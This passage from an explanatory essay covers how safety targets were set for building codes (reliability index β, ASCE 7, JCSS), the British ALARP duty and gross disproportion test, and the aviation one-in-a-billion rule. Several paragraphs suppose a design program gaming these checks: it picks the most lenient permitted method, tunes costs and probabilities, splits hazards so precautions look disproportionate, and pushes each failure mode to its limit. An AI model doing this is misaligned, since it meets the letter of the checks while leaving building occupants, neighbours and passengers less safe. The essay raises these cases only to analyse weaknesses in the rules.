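The next step was to calculate β for members that just satisfied the codes of 1979. For beams under ordinary floor and snow loads, typical values were 2.5 to 3.1, and steel and concrete were very similar. Values for other members and loads varied more. Concrete beams with the minimum shear reinforcement had a β of about 2.0. Brick walls had a β of 7.4 if the workmanship had been inspected and 4.7 otherwise. β was close to 2 where wind was the main load, and for steel beams under earthquake loads it was 2.0 in Boston and 1.5 in Los Angeles.

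Even a single code could produce designs of very different weight and reliability. Galambos designed one floor beam by each of the two methods that the 1978 American steel specification allowed. The first method led to a beam weighing 62 pounds per foot, with a reliability index β of 5.6, and the second to a beam weighing 50 pounds per foot, with a β of 3.5. Part of the difference arose because the nearest suitable beam in the catalog happened to be about 8% stronger than the first method required, which added 0.4 to that beam's β.

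Galambos's paper also contains an arithmetic error. It takes the average strength of these beams as 1.17 times nominal, but the ratios it gives multiply to 1.11, which would make the indices about 5.3 and 3.2. The comparison still holds after the correction. Two competent engineers could have followed the same specification exactly, and one would have used 24% more steel than the other.

### How the targets were chosen

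The study picked three targets from this scatter: 3.0 for permanent loads combined with floor loads or snow, 2.5 for combinations that included wind, and 1.75 for those that included earthquakes. It stayed close to existing practice on the grounds that codes should change cautiously and that the profession generally agreed ordinary beams and columns were satisfactory.

Generations of committees had adjusted allowable stresses by experience, and the buildings had mostly stood up. The study measured the failure chance that this process had produced, 1 in 740, which nobody had explicitly decided was acceptable. Starr had used the accident record, whereas the study relied on design rules and a general belief that they worked.

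The lower targets for wind and earthquakes are harder to defend, since a collapse endangers people just as much whatever causes it. The four engineers recognized this and set out the profession's options. Engineers could show that real buildings resist wind better than the calculations suggest, perhaps because walls and cladding share the load. They could concede that floors were stronger than necessary, or find a reason why less safety was right for wind and earthquakes. Otherwise, they should raise the requirements. The four left the choice open because they thought the whole profession should debate it, and they kept the existing levels in the meantime.

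One great advantage of calibrating a target to past practice, rather than setting it from scratch, is that consistent errors in the method largely cancel. If the method underestimates the strength of every beam by 20%, it does so both for the old beams that set the target and for the new ones that have to meet it. The method can therefore produce sensible safety factors even though its calculated probabilities of failure shouldn't be taken literally. But the errors cancel only while new buildings resemble old ones. If cladding helped older frames resist the wind and the calculation left this out, a new building with flimsier cladding can have the same calculated β and be less safe.

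### From targets to factors

The last step was to find factors that would reproduce the targets. For each mix of loads, the engineers calculated the strength that would give exactly the target β. They then chose a fixed set of factors that minimized the sum of the squared differences between the strengths the factors required and these calculated strengths, giving more weight to the mixes they thought were common. The weights were their best estimates, based on little data. The method also penalizes a beam that is too weak no more than one that is too strong by the same amount. The engineers knew that other formulas could penalize weakness more heavily, but preferred a simple one for a first attempt.

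The best factor on permanent load was about 1.10, but the study set it at 1.2 because "it is doubtful that the profession would accept this low a value". With that factor fixed, the best factor on floor load was 2.10 for steel beams and between 1.6 and 1.85 for concrete ones. Designers would not have wanted a different load factor for each material, so the study used 1.6 for all of them, and for snow as well. The committees for each material could then make up the difference through a resistance factor, which reduces the calculated strength.

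A beam like the one in the first section, with a load of 40 kilonewtons, illustrates the effect. If half the load is permanent and half comes from people and furniture, the factored load is 1.2 × 20 + 1.6 × 20, or 56 kilonewtons. With the resistance factor of 0.85 that the steel committee proposed for beams, the nominal strength must be at least 56/0.85, or about 66, so the overall safety factor is 1.65. Such a beam can carry 1.07 × 66, or 70.5, on average, the average load is 41, and β is about 2.9. If only 5 of the 40 kilonewtons were permanent load, the beam would need a strength of 73.

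The new rules also require the designer to multiply the weight by 0.9 and the wind by 1.3 when the two act against each other. For the tower, the stresses become 360 from weight and 650 from wind, which leaves a net tension of 290. A material that can take only 200 fails the check.

The new factors made safety more even. In a set of typical steel beams, β ranged from 2.5 to 3.0, compared with 2.1 to 3.1 under the old specification. The material committees still had a good deal of freedom. The steel committee could lower β for an ordinary beam from about 3.1 to 2.5 by raising the resistance factor from 0.80 to 0.90. The study's examples use a β of 4.5 for bolts in tension, because a connection is cheap to strengthen and its failure can be very serious, and 3.5 for concrete members that break without warning.

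A designer who looks up 1.2, 1.6 and 0.85 can't see any of this. One of the numbers is higher than the calculation supported because engineers wouldn't have accepted a lower one, and another is a compromise between materials. A program can apply all three perfectly, but it can't determine from them which differences in safety were intentional.

### Deriving a target from costs

An alternative to matching past practice is to weigh the cost of added safety against the losses it prevents. *Sustainability potential of safe structures* (Köhler, 2024) gives the expected cost of a structure as C(p) + P(p) × H, where p is a design choice such as the thickness of a beam, C is the construction cost, P is the probability of failure, and H is the loss if the structure fails. A thicker beam raises the construction cost but lowers the expected loss from failure, and the best design has the lowest total.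 Code writers can then choose safety factors that lead designers to that thickness.

Suppose a collapse would cost $5 million, and each increase of 0.5 in β costs $5,000. Going from 2.5 to 3.0 reduces the expected loss from about $31,000 to $6,750, which is clearly worth it. Going from 3.0 to 3.5 saves another $5,600 and is just worth it, but going from 3.5 to 4.0 saves only $1,000. If the collapse would cost ten times as much, the best target would be 4.0. A tenfold change in the cost of a collapse moves the target by only 0.5, so the people who set it need only a rough estimate of that cost.

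The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an expert group that publishes guidance on structural reliability, has used this approach to propose a table of targets in *Target Reliability*. The standard case is an office or apartment building for which extra safety has a normal cost. Its one-year target is a β of 4.2, or a failure chance of about 1 in 100,000. The target falls to 3.1 for a farm building that would be expensive to strengthen, and rises to 4.7 for a hospital or major bridge that would be cheap to strengthen. If the total cost, including the damage from a failure, would be more than ten times the construction cost and very large in absolute terms, the committee recommends a full analysis, which may show that the structure should not be built.

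The committee's β of 4.2 is for one year, while the β of 3.0 is for 50. If the years are independent, 4.2 for one year is equivalent to about 3.2 for 50, so the two approaches arrive at similar levels of safety. This agreement is some evidence that past practice was not badly wrong, but it is weaker than it seems because JCSS used simple example structures and describes its values as compatible with calibration studies, so past practice probably had some influence on them.

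The committee's reasoning is also an argument for lower targets in earthquakes, which the 1980 study lacked. Where the load or the strength is very uncertain, each increase in β takes a lot of extra material, so the best balance comes at a lower level of safety. By the same reasoning, existing buildings should usually have lower targets than new ones, because strengthening them is expensive. This is a reasonable defense of the low earthquake target, but the 1980 number was a measurement of what codes had been providing.

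A collapse is much harder to price when people may die in it. The committee concedes that the best level is then controversial, and suggests comparing the cost per life saved with the cost in similar systems. But that cost reflects what people have paid in the past, so this method also depends on past practice. Köhler points out that codes also take little or no account of carbon emissions, although construction produces more than 20% of human greenhouse gas emissions. Including them would change the best design, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give them against the risk of a collapse.

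### Targets in current codes

The American targets have changed little. The loading standard that grew out of the 1980 work is now ASCE 7, which the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) describes as the nationally adopted standard for general structural design. In *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22*, Maguire, Bean and colleagues (2022) report that the 2022 edition still has a β of 3.0 for ordinary buildings when a member would bend before breaking. They convert this to an annual failure chance of 3 in 100,000, which is about 1 in 740 over 50 years.

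The rules now achieve the target more closely. The factor of 1.6 on snow came from averaging the statistics of eight places. That made it too high for Minneapolis, where it snows every winter and the worst winter isn't so different from a normal one. It was too low for Baltimore, where the snow usually melts between storms but once in a long while a very heavy fall stays on the roofs. The 2022 edition replaced the single factor with a map of loads calculated for each place, which raised Baltimore's ground snow load from 40 pounds per square foot (25 multiplied by the old factor) to 60. For two sample metal buildings there, the higher load added about 1% to the total cost.

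Local people had noticed the problem long before the national committee fixed it. Baltimore County, Denver and Portland had replaced the national snow loads with their own, and engineers in Colorado had known for years that real loads could exceed the published ones. A program using only the national standard would have designed Baltimore roofs for 40 pounds per square foot and reported that they complied.

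The new map has limits too. Maguire and colleagues had to estimate loads with a return period of thousands of years from records that often cover less than 50. They also calculated the loads for only one kind of member, a steel beam under a flat, light roof, so reliability may not be uniform for other roofs. Future conditions may not resemble the records either. *Forward-Looking Codes and Standards*, a workshop report by Obeysekera, Goupil and colleagues for the US standards institute NIST, lists reliability under changing conditions as a research need for future codes.

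For earthquakes, ASCE 7 now sets targets for the chance that a building collapses. According to *Tsunami Design Target Reliabilities* (Chock, 2017), the target for an ordinary building is at most a 1% chance of partial or total collapse in 50 years, and at most a 10% chance in the strongest earthquake the standard considers. For essential facilities, the limits are 0.3% and about 3%. These targets apply to the whole building, whereas the 1980 targets applied to individual members. A β of 1.75 means a 4% chance that a given beam or column reaches its limit, which would not necessarily make the building collapse.

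When the society added rules for tsunamis in 2016, the committee had very little past practice to calibrate against. Chock simulated at least a million random combinations of water depth, debris and column strength to see how often a column designed to the new rules would fail. In the largest tsunami considered, the failure rate for ordinary buildings was 7.5%, close to the 10% for earthquakes. Chock then recommended the simulated values as targets for engineers who want to use other methods. So even here the targets came from the results of a set of rules, after a comparison with a risk the profession had already accepted.

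| Target | Period | β | Chance of failure | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor and snow loads, National Bureau of Standards | 50 years | 3.0 | 0.13% | one member |
| Wind, same study | 50 years | 2.5 | 0.6% | one member |
| Earthquake, same study | 50 years | 1.75 | 4% | one member |
| Typical office building, JCSS | 1 year | 4.2 | 0.001% | the structure, or its main way of failing |
| Earthquake in ASCE 7, Chock | 50 years | – | 1% | part or all of the building |

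Europe's common structural codes, the Eurocodes, leave more of this to governments. BSI's *Eurocodes from European ambition to the next generation of structural standards* explains that each country can set its own safety levels and supply its own climate data. A second generation is now arriving, and *Eurocodes evolution* (Denton, Nethercot and colleagues, 2024) describes a period when both generations will be in use. A program that checks a design against "the Eurocode" therefore has to use the right generation and the right country's values. Köhler sees the national choices as a chance for countries to save material and carbon, which would mean deliberately moving away from inherited safety levels.

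### What the calculated probability leaves out

The biggest omission is human error. The JCSS targets apply to structures as designed rather than as built, and they exclude failures due to human error, ignorance or non-structural causes. They also assume that someone supervises design and construction to catch gross errors. Suppose designers or builders make a serious mistake in one building in 100, and one in five of those buildings fails within 50 years. That adds 0.2% to the chance of failure, more than the 0.13% for a β of 3.0. Raising β to 4.0 would remove nearly all of the 0.13%, but it would not reduce the 0.2% if the mistakes are bad enough.

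Supervision does affect the calculation when it makes materials less variable, as it did for the inspected brick walls. *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025) proposes letting designers use smaller factors when tighter quality control has reduced the variation in a material. In the earlier example, reducing V_R from 0.13 to 0.10 would lower the required ratio of strength to load from 1.9 to about 1.8. The smaller factor is justified as long as the inspections take place. A program that searches for the lightest design will always use the smaller factor, so someone has to check that the inspections are carried out.

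The calculation also covers only the listed loads, which in the 1980 study were permanent loads, occupants, snow, wind and earthquakes. The study left out rainwater that collects on a sagging roof, temperature changes and loads during construction, although it suggested that a designer might use the factor of 1.6 for rain. Codes had to deal separately with explosions and other accidents that remove part of a building, and the rules for preventing the collapse that can follow date from after 1968.

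Finally, most of these indices describe one member at a time. If a structure needs all ten of its members to hold, and each has a β of 3.0 and fails independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 1.3%, and the β of the whole structure is only 2.2. In many real buildings the load can move to neighboring members, which makes the structure safer than its individual members. JCSS advises a higher target for structures with several equally important ways of failing. Optimization tends to produce such structures, because a program that removes all spare material leaves many members at their limit together, whereas most buildings have only a few members near it.

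### The user that a code assumes

Code writers expect a competent person to fill these gaps. The 2022 edition of ASCE 7, *Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings and Other Structures*, states in its front matter that ASCE does not intend its standards to replace the sound judgment of a competent professional, and that the standard "should not be used without the user's competent knowledge for a given application".

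The 1980 study gives some technical content to this idea, which could otherwise be dismissed as legal boilerplate because the same page disclaims liability for almost everything. The study divides design into three steps: identify all the ways a structure might fail, decide how safe it should be against each, and check the design. For a normal building, the committee has already done the first two, and the designer does the third. For an unusual building, the designer may have to do all three. A checker does only the third step, and it cannot determine from the factors or formulas when a building has stopped being normal. A program that searches widely for cheap designs is also more likely than most engineers to propose an unusual one.

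The 1980 study also allowed for differences in how engineers apply codes. It treated departures from the idealized use of a standard as another source of uncertainty, often estimated from experience, and added it to the coefficient of variation. This makes sense if strict and loose readings average out, but not if a program tries every permitted method and keeps the lightest result. Suppose the most lenient permitted reading gives a member 15% less strength than the average reading. A designer who always chose it would reduce the β in the earlier example from 3.0 to 2.2 and make the calculated chance of failure about nine times as high, though every design would still comply with the code.

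The assumption that a code's user is competent can still hold when a program does the designing, if a qualified engineer reviews the result and is answerable for it. Besides a list of passed checks, the engineer would need to see which of the permitted methods the program used, how much lighter the structure is than the other methods would have made it, and whether anyone has built something similar before. The program could easily report the first two, but the third requires a record of past buildings, and the code contains only the factors people derived from them.

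## British law on reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

British workplace safety law requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable", but sets no safety factor or reliability index for them to meet. Risk specialists usually call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main safety regulator, calls the person or organization with this duty the "dutyholder", which can be anyone from a shopkeeper to the operator of a chemical plant.

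### From a mine roadway to a general duty

The test of what is reasonably practicable comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only after showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes this ruling, which inspectors still use.

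Under Edwards, an owner must take a precaution even if it costs slightly more than it is worth, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject. To be excused, the owner has to prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million is grossly disproportionate if it saves five workers from bruised knees, but obviously not if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people.

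The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 gave employers a general duty to protect their workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable. If the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) prosecutes, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

### Three regions of risk

The Edwards test sets no upper limit on risk, so read literally, it would let an operator impose a very high risk if reducing it cost enough. HSE closed this gap in 1988 with a document on nuclear power stations, *The Tolerability of Risk*, which divided risks into three regions. Operators must reduce an unacceptable risk almost regardless of cost. A tolerable risk may continue if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A "broadly acceptable" risk is so low that regulators normally don't ask for further reductions. When HSE republished the document, it noted that regulators were increasingly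 applying the approach to other major industrial risks, though not always with the same limits. In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry.

The framework sets the upper limit on the risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The broadly acceptable level is 1 in a million a year. These figures apply to a person, unlike the targets in structural codes, which apply to a beam or a building.

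The upper limits are not demanding. A worker exposed to a risk of 1 in 1,000 every year for 40 years has about a 4% chance of dying from it. According to HSE, the average British worker's risk of a fatal accident is below 1 in 100,000 a year, so most employers are already at less than a hundredth of the limit. Nearly all the protection the law adds for their workers has to come from the ALARP duty.

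### A decision with numbers

Suppose a chemical works has ten tanks of chlorine. The operator estimates that one of them will have a major release about once in 10,000 years, killing 20 people. A system that detects leaks and closes valves automatically would prevent nine releases in ten. It costs £400,000 and lasts 25 years. Over that time it would prevent an average of 20 × 1/10,000 × 0.9 × 25 = 0.045 deaths.

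To compare 0.045 deaths with £400,000, the operator needs a value for preventing a fatality. This value measures what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to lower their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of preventing a fatality would be £2 million. Guidance for inspectors once used about £1 million, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, gave £1.65 million for 2008, so £2 million is a reasonable round figure for an example.

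The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends that departments use such values consistently, which would mean spending more on some risks and less on others. The J-value, a rival method, sets the spending limit differently, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Review of the J-value literature* concluded that the method's strong assumptions about human preferences make it much less robust.

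At £2 million per death, the shutoff system's benefit is £90,000, and it costs 4.4 times as much. Whether the operator has to buy it depends on the disproportion factor, the multiple of the benefit at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's own list, puts the rule as a formula: a measure is not worth doing if costs divided by benefits exceed the factor. The ceiling on spending is therefore

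deaths averted × value of preventing a fatality × disproportion factor.

No court has fixed the factor, and HSE has deliberately not produced a formula for it, so there are only rules of thumb. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. For chemical plants and other major hazards, the HSE document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* uses a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable level of risk and at least 10 at the upper limit. Inspectors use their judgment between those two levels.

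If a release would have a 30% chance of killing the works' nearest neighbor, that person's risk is 3 in 100,000 a year, which is between the two levels. The table shows the ceiling for this estimate and for estimates ten times lower and higher.

| Estimated releases | Neighbor's annual risk | Benefit of the system | Ceiling, factor 2 | Ceiling, factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 years | 3 in a million | £9,000 | £18,000 | £90,000 |
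| 1 in 10,000 years | 3 in 100,000 | £90,000 | £180,000 | £900,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 3 in 10,000 | £900,000 | £1.8 million | £9 million |

On the middle estimate, the operator can refuse to spend £400,000 if the factor is 2 but has to spend it if the factor is 10. The risk estimate matters even more, because it affects both the benefit and the factor. With one release in 100,000 years, the neighbor's risk is close to the broadly acceptable level, the factor is probably about 2, and the most the operator has to spend is £18,000. With one in 1,000 years, the neighbor's risk is above the limit for the public, and the operator has to reduce it whatever the table shows. HSE accepts that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by ten times or more, so the operator of this plant can't rely on the calculation alone to decide.

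Smaller choices also affect the result. HSE discounts future safety benefits at an effective 1.5% a year, which reduces the £90,000 to about £75,000. Savings to the operator are deducted from the cost, so if the system also prevented £50,000 of lost production, the net cost would be £350,000.

### What the duty adds to a limit

A designer can stop once a beam complies with its code, even at 100% utilization, but ALARP sets no such stopping point. The withdrawn guidance for chemical sites reduced the duty to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" HSE expected only a few operators to have nothing left to suggest short of closing the plant.

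HSE tells its staff that ALARP doesn't require every conceivable precaution or mean there will be no accidents, and that a standard a few companies have chosen to adopt doesn't bind everyone else. An old plant may not have to meet the standard for a new one, because refitting usually costs more. But operators have to keep reviewing whether their precautions are enough, and new technology may make a precaution reasonably practicable that wasn't before.

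Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation like the one for the chlorine works. Inspectors start from "relevant good practice", the precautions that HSE has recognized as satisfying the law after discussions with employers, unions, trade associations and others. If recognized good practice for chlorine tanks includes automatic shutoff, the operator has to fit it or show that something else works at least as well, regardless of the ratio of 4.4. HSE does not allow a cost-benefit analysis to undermine existing good practice, or to be the only argument in an ALARP decision.

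Good practice comes first because the people who agreed on it have already weighed the costs and risks. In this respect it is like a design code, and it has the same weakness, since the original weighing may not fit a new case. HSE therefore makes the operator show that the practice is relevant and up to date, and notes that most guidance for onshore industries doesn't deal adequately with risks to the public. Where good practice doesn't cover a risk, the operator has to go back to comparing the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

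The operator of a major hazard site also has to defend the result in a written safety case or report, and a team of inspectors decides collectively whether any disproportion is gross. The inspectors may ask why the operator rejected an option or never considered it, and the operator can't simply reply that the calculated risk is below a limit.

Dutch law relies more on a fixed limit. The risk of death from a hazardous site at homes, schools and hospitals generally may not exceed 1 in a million a year, calculated for an imaginary person who is always there, unprotected. A planner can draw the limit as a line on a map and see which houses are inside it. In the example, the neighbor's risk is about 30 times too high, so the house and the works could not normally be so close, however expensive it would be to separate them. British law could allow it if the operator had taken every reasonably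 practicable precaution.

So the Dutch rule protects this neighbor better. Below 1 in a million, the British rule tends to protect better, because the Dutch limit itself requires nothing more, while a British operator still has to take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable. Dutch authorities also have to use judgment, since they must consider accidents that could kill many people at once. But a program could treat the line on the map as a constraint and move the tanks until the nearest house was just outside it. It could do the same with ALARP only if someone first replaced the duty with a formula.

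### Passing the calculation and missing the duty

A program could use the disproportion factor as a formula, rejecting each precaution whose cost exceeds the ceiling the factor sets and reporting that the remaining risk is ALARP. If the program is also designed to minimize the operator's spending, any error that makes precautions look expensive or accidents look rare will help reduce that spending. HSE's guidance deals with several such errors because operators also have a reason to make them.

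Costs are the easiest figures to distort. An operator could price a more elaborate shutoff system at £1 million, find that this is 11 times the benefit, and reject automatic shutoff altogether. HSE accepts only realistic costs for a solution that is fit for purpose.

Probabilities are harder to check, because a wide range of estimates may be defensible. Suppose the operator raises the estimated cost of the £400,000 system by half, halves the release rate, and divides the number of deaths by 1.5. A reviewer might accept each change on its own, but together they raise the ratio from 4.4 to 20. HSE asks for cautious best estimates. It also expects operators facing great uncertainty, or a worst case that would kill many people, to take precautions that look reasonable at first sight, without waiting for better numbers. HSE also wants a sensitivity analysis, in which the operator changes the inputs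 and reports how much the answer changes, especially if the operator is using the calculation to reject a precaution. A program could do this very thoroughly, but it could equally use the results to find the most favorable inputs.

Assessing each part of a hazard separately can have an even larger effect. The release rate of once in 10,000 years is for all ten tanks. Each tank alone has a release once in 100,000 years, so the shutoff system's benefit for that tank is only £9,000. The £400,000 system then appears to cost 44 times its benefit, although it would protect all ten tanks. The neighbor's risk from each tank is also only 3 in a million. HSE counters this by requiring operators to consider the risk from the whole activity, both to the person at greatest risk and to everyone together. That works within one operator's site, but no operator has to include the risks from other sites nearby.

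A related error is moving a risk to people the calculation leaves out. Keeping chlorine in small drums instead of large tanks makes a catastrophic release less likely, but workers may be exposed each time they change a drum. HSE requires the operator to subtract the added risk to those workers from the benefit, to the extent that the operator controls that risk.

The order in which a program considers options can also change the outcome. Suppose an alarm costing £100,000 would prevent 70% of the deaths, a benefit of £70,000. Its cost is only 1.4 times its benefit, so the operator installs it. The remaining risk is valued at £30,000. If the shutoff system would remove 90% of that, its benefit is now £27,000 and its cost is about 15 times as much. Installing the alarm first has made the shutoff system look grossly disproportionate, although it protects people better. HSE therefore requires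 operators to judge every option, and every combination of options, against the same starting point. They may not choose a much cheaper but less protective option if the better one is reasonably practicable.

None of these rules helps with a precaution that nobody has thought of. HSE treats listing the possible precautions as a team effort and requires face-to-face discussion with the operator when many people could die. It has also commissioned a database of precautions for inspectors to consult. But if neither side can find another precaution that looks reasonable, HSE accepts that the risk is ALARP. A program that only ranks the options it is given will miss any precaution left off the list. One that searches accident reports and the designs of similar plants might well produce a better list than either team, but only if its designers reward it for finding precautions as well as for rejecting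 them.

"Reverse ALARP" uses the same calculation to justify removing existing protection. Suppose the shutoff system is already installed, costs £40,000 a year to maintain and prevents 0.0018 deaths a year, worth £3,600. The cost is 11 times the benefit, so the operator proposes to disconnect the system. HSE allows this only in exceptional cases, such as when a substance turns out to be far less toxic than people thought or when far fewer people are now at risk. However, an operator that has voluntarily exceeded good practice may return to it.

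A precaution that is not worth buying may still be worth keeping, because the operator has already paid for the equipment and would save only its upkeep by removing it. The estimated risk may also be low because the protection has been working. A program that designs a new plant has no existing protection to remove, so it can leave out a feature that every earlier plant had without breaking the rule against removing protection. If that feature never became recognized good practice, the calculation may be the only check on leaving it out.

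### Vague or wasteful

One could object that nobody can know in advance what the gross disproportion test requires. HSE concedes that there is no simple formula and that judging whether a risk is ALARP can be hard, but it sees this flexibility as an advantage because operators can choose the method that suits them. That is a good answer for a small business with familiar hazards, which can follow good practice for most decisions, but it is much less helpful for a company designing a new kind of reactor.

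The most forceful recent criticism came from the UK's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) blamed excessive caution for part of the high cost of British nuclear projects. For example, a developer sought British approval for the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a proven design. Some inspectors objected to how high it would lift spent fuel, because Sizewell B, a different type of reactor, had a limit of 30 centimeters. One alternative would have required a 230-meter ramp. The regulator eventually accepted the original design after considerable expense.

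The same reactor was fitted with extra air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The taskforce puts the risk of fatal cancer at 5% per sievert. If the limit is the public one of 1 millisievert a year, the filters reduced the most exposed person's risk by about 5 in a billion a year. At £2 million per death, this is worth one penny a year. Even if the operator had to spend ten times the value of the benefit, that would be only ten pence a year for each such person. The gross disproportion test would not have required the filters unless an enormous number of people were exposed.

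These examples are stronger evidence against how people apply ALARP than against the test itself. Fingleton describes operators who add precautions because they expect arguing with the regulator to cost more, and regulators who let them. The Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue about earthquake protection for a new building, and saved about £94 million and nine months without any change in the law.

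Fingleton makes a stronger case against the regulator's numerical targets. The Office for Nuclear Regulation took the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million, divided it by the 5% chance of death per sievert, and got a dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources, and a transatlantic flight adds 0.08. The regulator meant 0.02 as the level below which inspectors should normally stop asking questions, but operators came to treat it as a design target. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues make a similar complaint about industry more widely in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

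The targets have also become stricter without new evidence of danger. In 2006 the regulator lowered some of them because average doses in the industry had fallen. Calibrating a building code to past practice keeps it roughly where it was, but these operators had a duty to keep improving, so their practice improved and the regulator tightened the targets to match. The standard for good practice can rise in the same way when inspectors judge each new plant against the latest one.

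Fingleton recommended that the government define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector and direct regulators to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there were strong reasons not to. The taskforce rejected a fixed level with no exceptions. It also wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with a test of what is "proportionate", based on the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people affected, the cost, and whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity altogether.

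The taskforce had some legal support for this. In *Baker v Quantum*, a 2011 Supreme Court case, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. Nail (2025) points out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the recommendation matters well beyond the nuclear industry.

The economic argument for a factor of 1 is that money has other uses. At a factor of 10, an operator may have to spend £20 million to prevent one death, when the same money could prevent ten deaths if spent on precautions that cost £2 million per death prevented. But an operator who saves the £20 million may spend none of it on safety, and the people who bear the risk may get nothing in return. A factor above 1 also compensates, crudely, for risk estimates that are too low, though it can allow for the same uncertainty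 twice if the analyst has already used cautious estimates. A high factor is therefore easiest to defend where the estimates are poor and the people at risk did not choose to be there.

The UK government accepted the taskforce's recommendations in principle but changed some of them. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, rather than abolish the term, and to ask an expert panel to clarify the three regions of risk. It left the tolerability framework and the legal dose limits unchanged. Its description of the current test is a concern because it reverses the test in Edwards, asking whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost rather than the cost to the benefit.

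Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the case for reform rests on assumption rather than evidence and plays down safety risks. Barristers warn in 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) that the taskforce's version of the proportionality test could affect every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act.

*Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported an assessment at the end of September that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had advanced significantly and that the new definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. By then the Office for Nuclear Regulation had issued a policy stating that good practice is a regulatory concept, not something the law prescribes. *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (nuclear-news, 2026) reported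 that the Office planned to publish its revised safety principles in December 2026. HSE is reviewing its own ALARP guidelines but does not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework.

If Parliament fixes a disproportion factor in the new definition, operators will know how much they have to spend, and a program will be able to design to exactly that amount, using whatever freedom it has over costs and probabilities. If Parliament instead lists considerations, the definition can still be criticised as vague, and a person will still have to weigh the considerations.

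## The one-in-a-billion rule for aircraft systems and the Boeing 737 MAX

The factor of 1.5 covers an airliner's structure. For its systems, such as the flight controls, hydraulics and electronics, regulators limit how often a failure may happen based on how severe its consequences would be. A failure that could destroy the aircraft may have an average probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. Like the ALARP calculation, this rule can be applied only after someone has judged the consequences. Boeing misjudged them for one system on the 737 MAX, and two aircraft crashed.

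### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the number for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the history in an appendix to its guidance for manufacturers, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, and assumed that an airliner had no more than a hundred different system failures that could be catastrophic. Each failure's share was therefore

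1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

Only the accident rate was close to a measurement, and the regulators rounded it to a power of ten. The one-tenth share of accidents caused by systems was a rough estimate. The regulators assumed there were a hundred possible catastrophic failures because adding up the probabilities of every hazard would have been "onerous and somewhat impractical". They also gave each failure an equal share of the risk, although some failures are much cheaper to prevent than others. The same reasoning would have given 6 in a billion if systems had caused 30% of accidents and an airliner had 50 possible catastrophic failures, or 1 in 10 billion with 5% and 500 failures.

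Any one type of failure at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour will probably never happen. If 1,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they fly 75 million hours, and the expected number of such failures is 0.075. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of a failure that nobody expects to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of the type. But a hundred different types of failure at the limit would cause seven or eight accidents in the same fleet. The fleet will do better only if most types of failure are much rarer than the rule requires. A program that saved weight by bringing each one up to the limit would remove that margin. It might exceed the limit, because the FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to three times the limit to allow for imprecise data.

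The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. By then, according to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), aircraft systems had become so complex that engineers could not always judge the effects of a failure responsibly from conventional analysis, tests and past data. The numbers have not changed since, because the FAA considers the resulting safety record acceptable. Code writers reasoned similarly when they calibrated new building codes to existing buildings. The FAA also warns that the numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

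Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. The only exception is for failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, and the FAA doesn't accept a probability calculation as evidence of that.

### Severity decides which number applies

The FAA's current guidance sorts failures that affect safety into four classes.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
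|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a small number of deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
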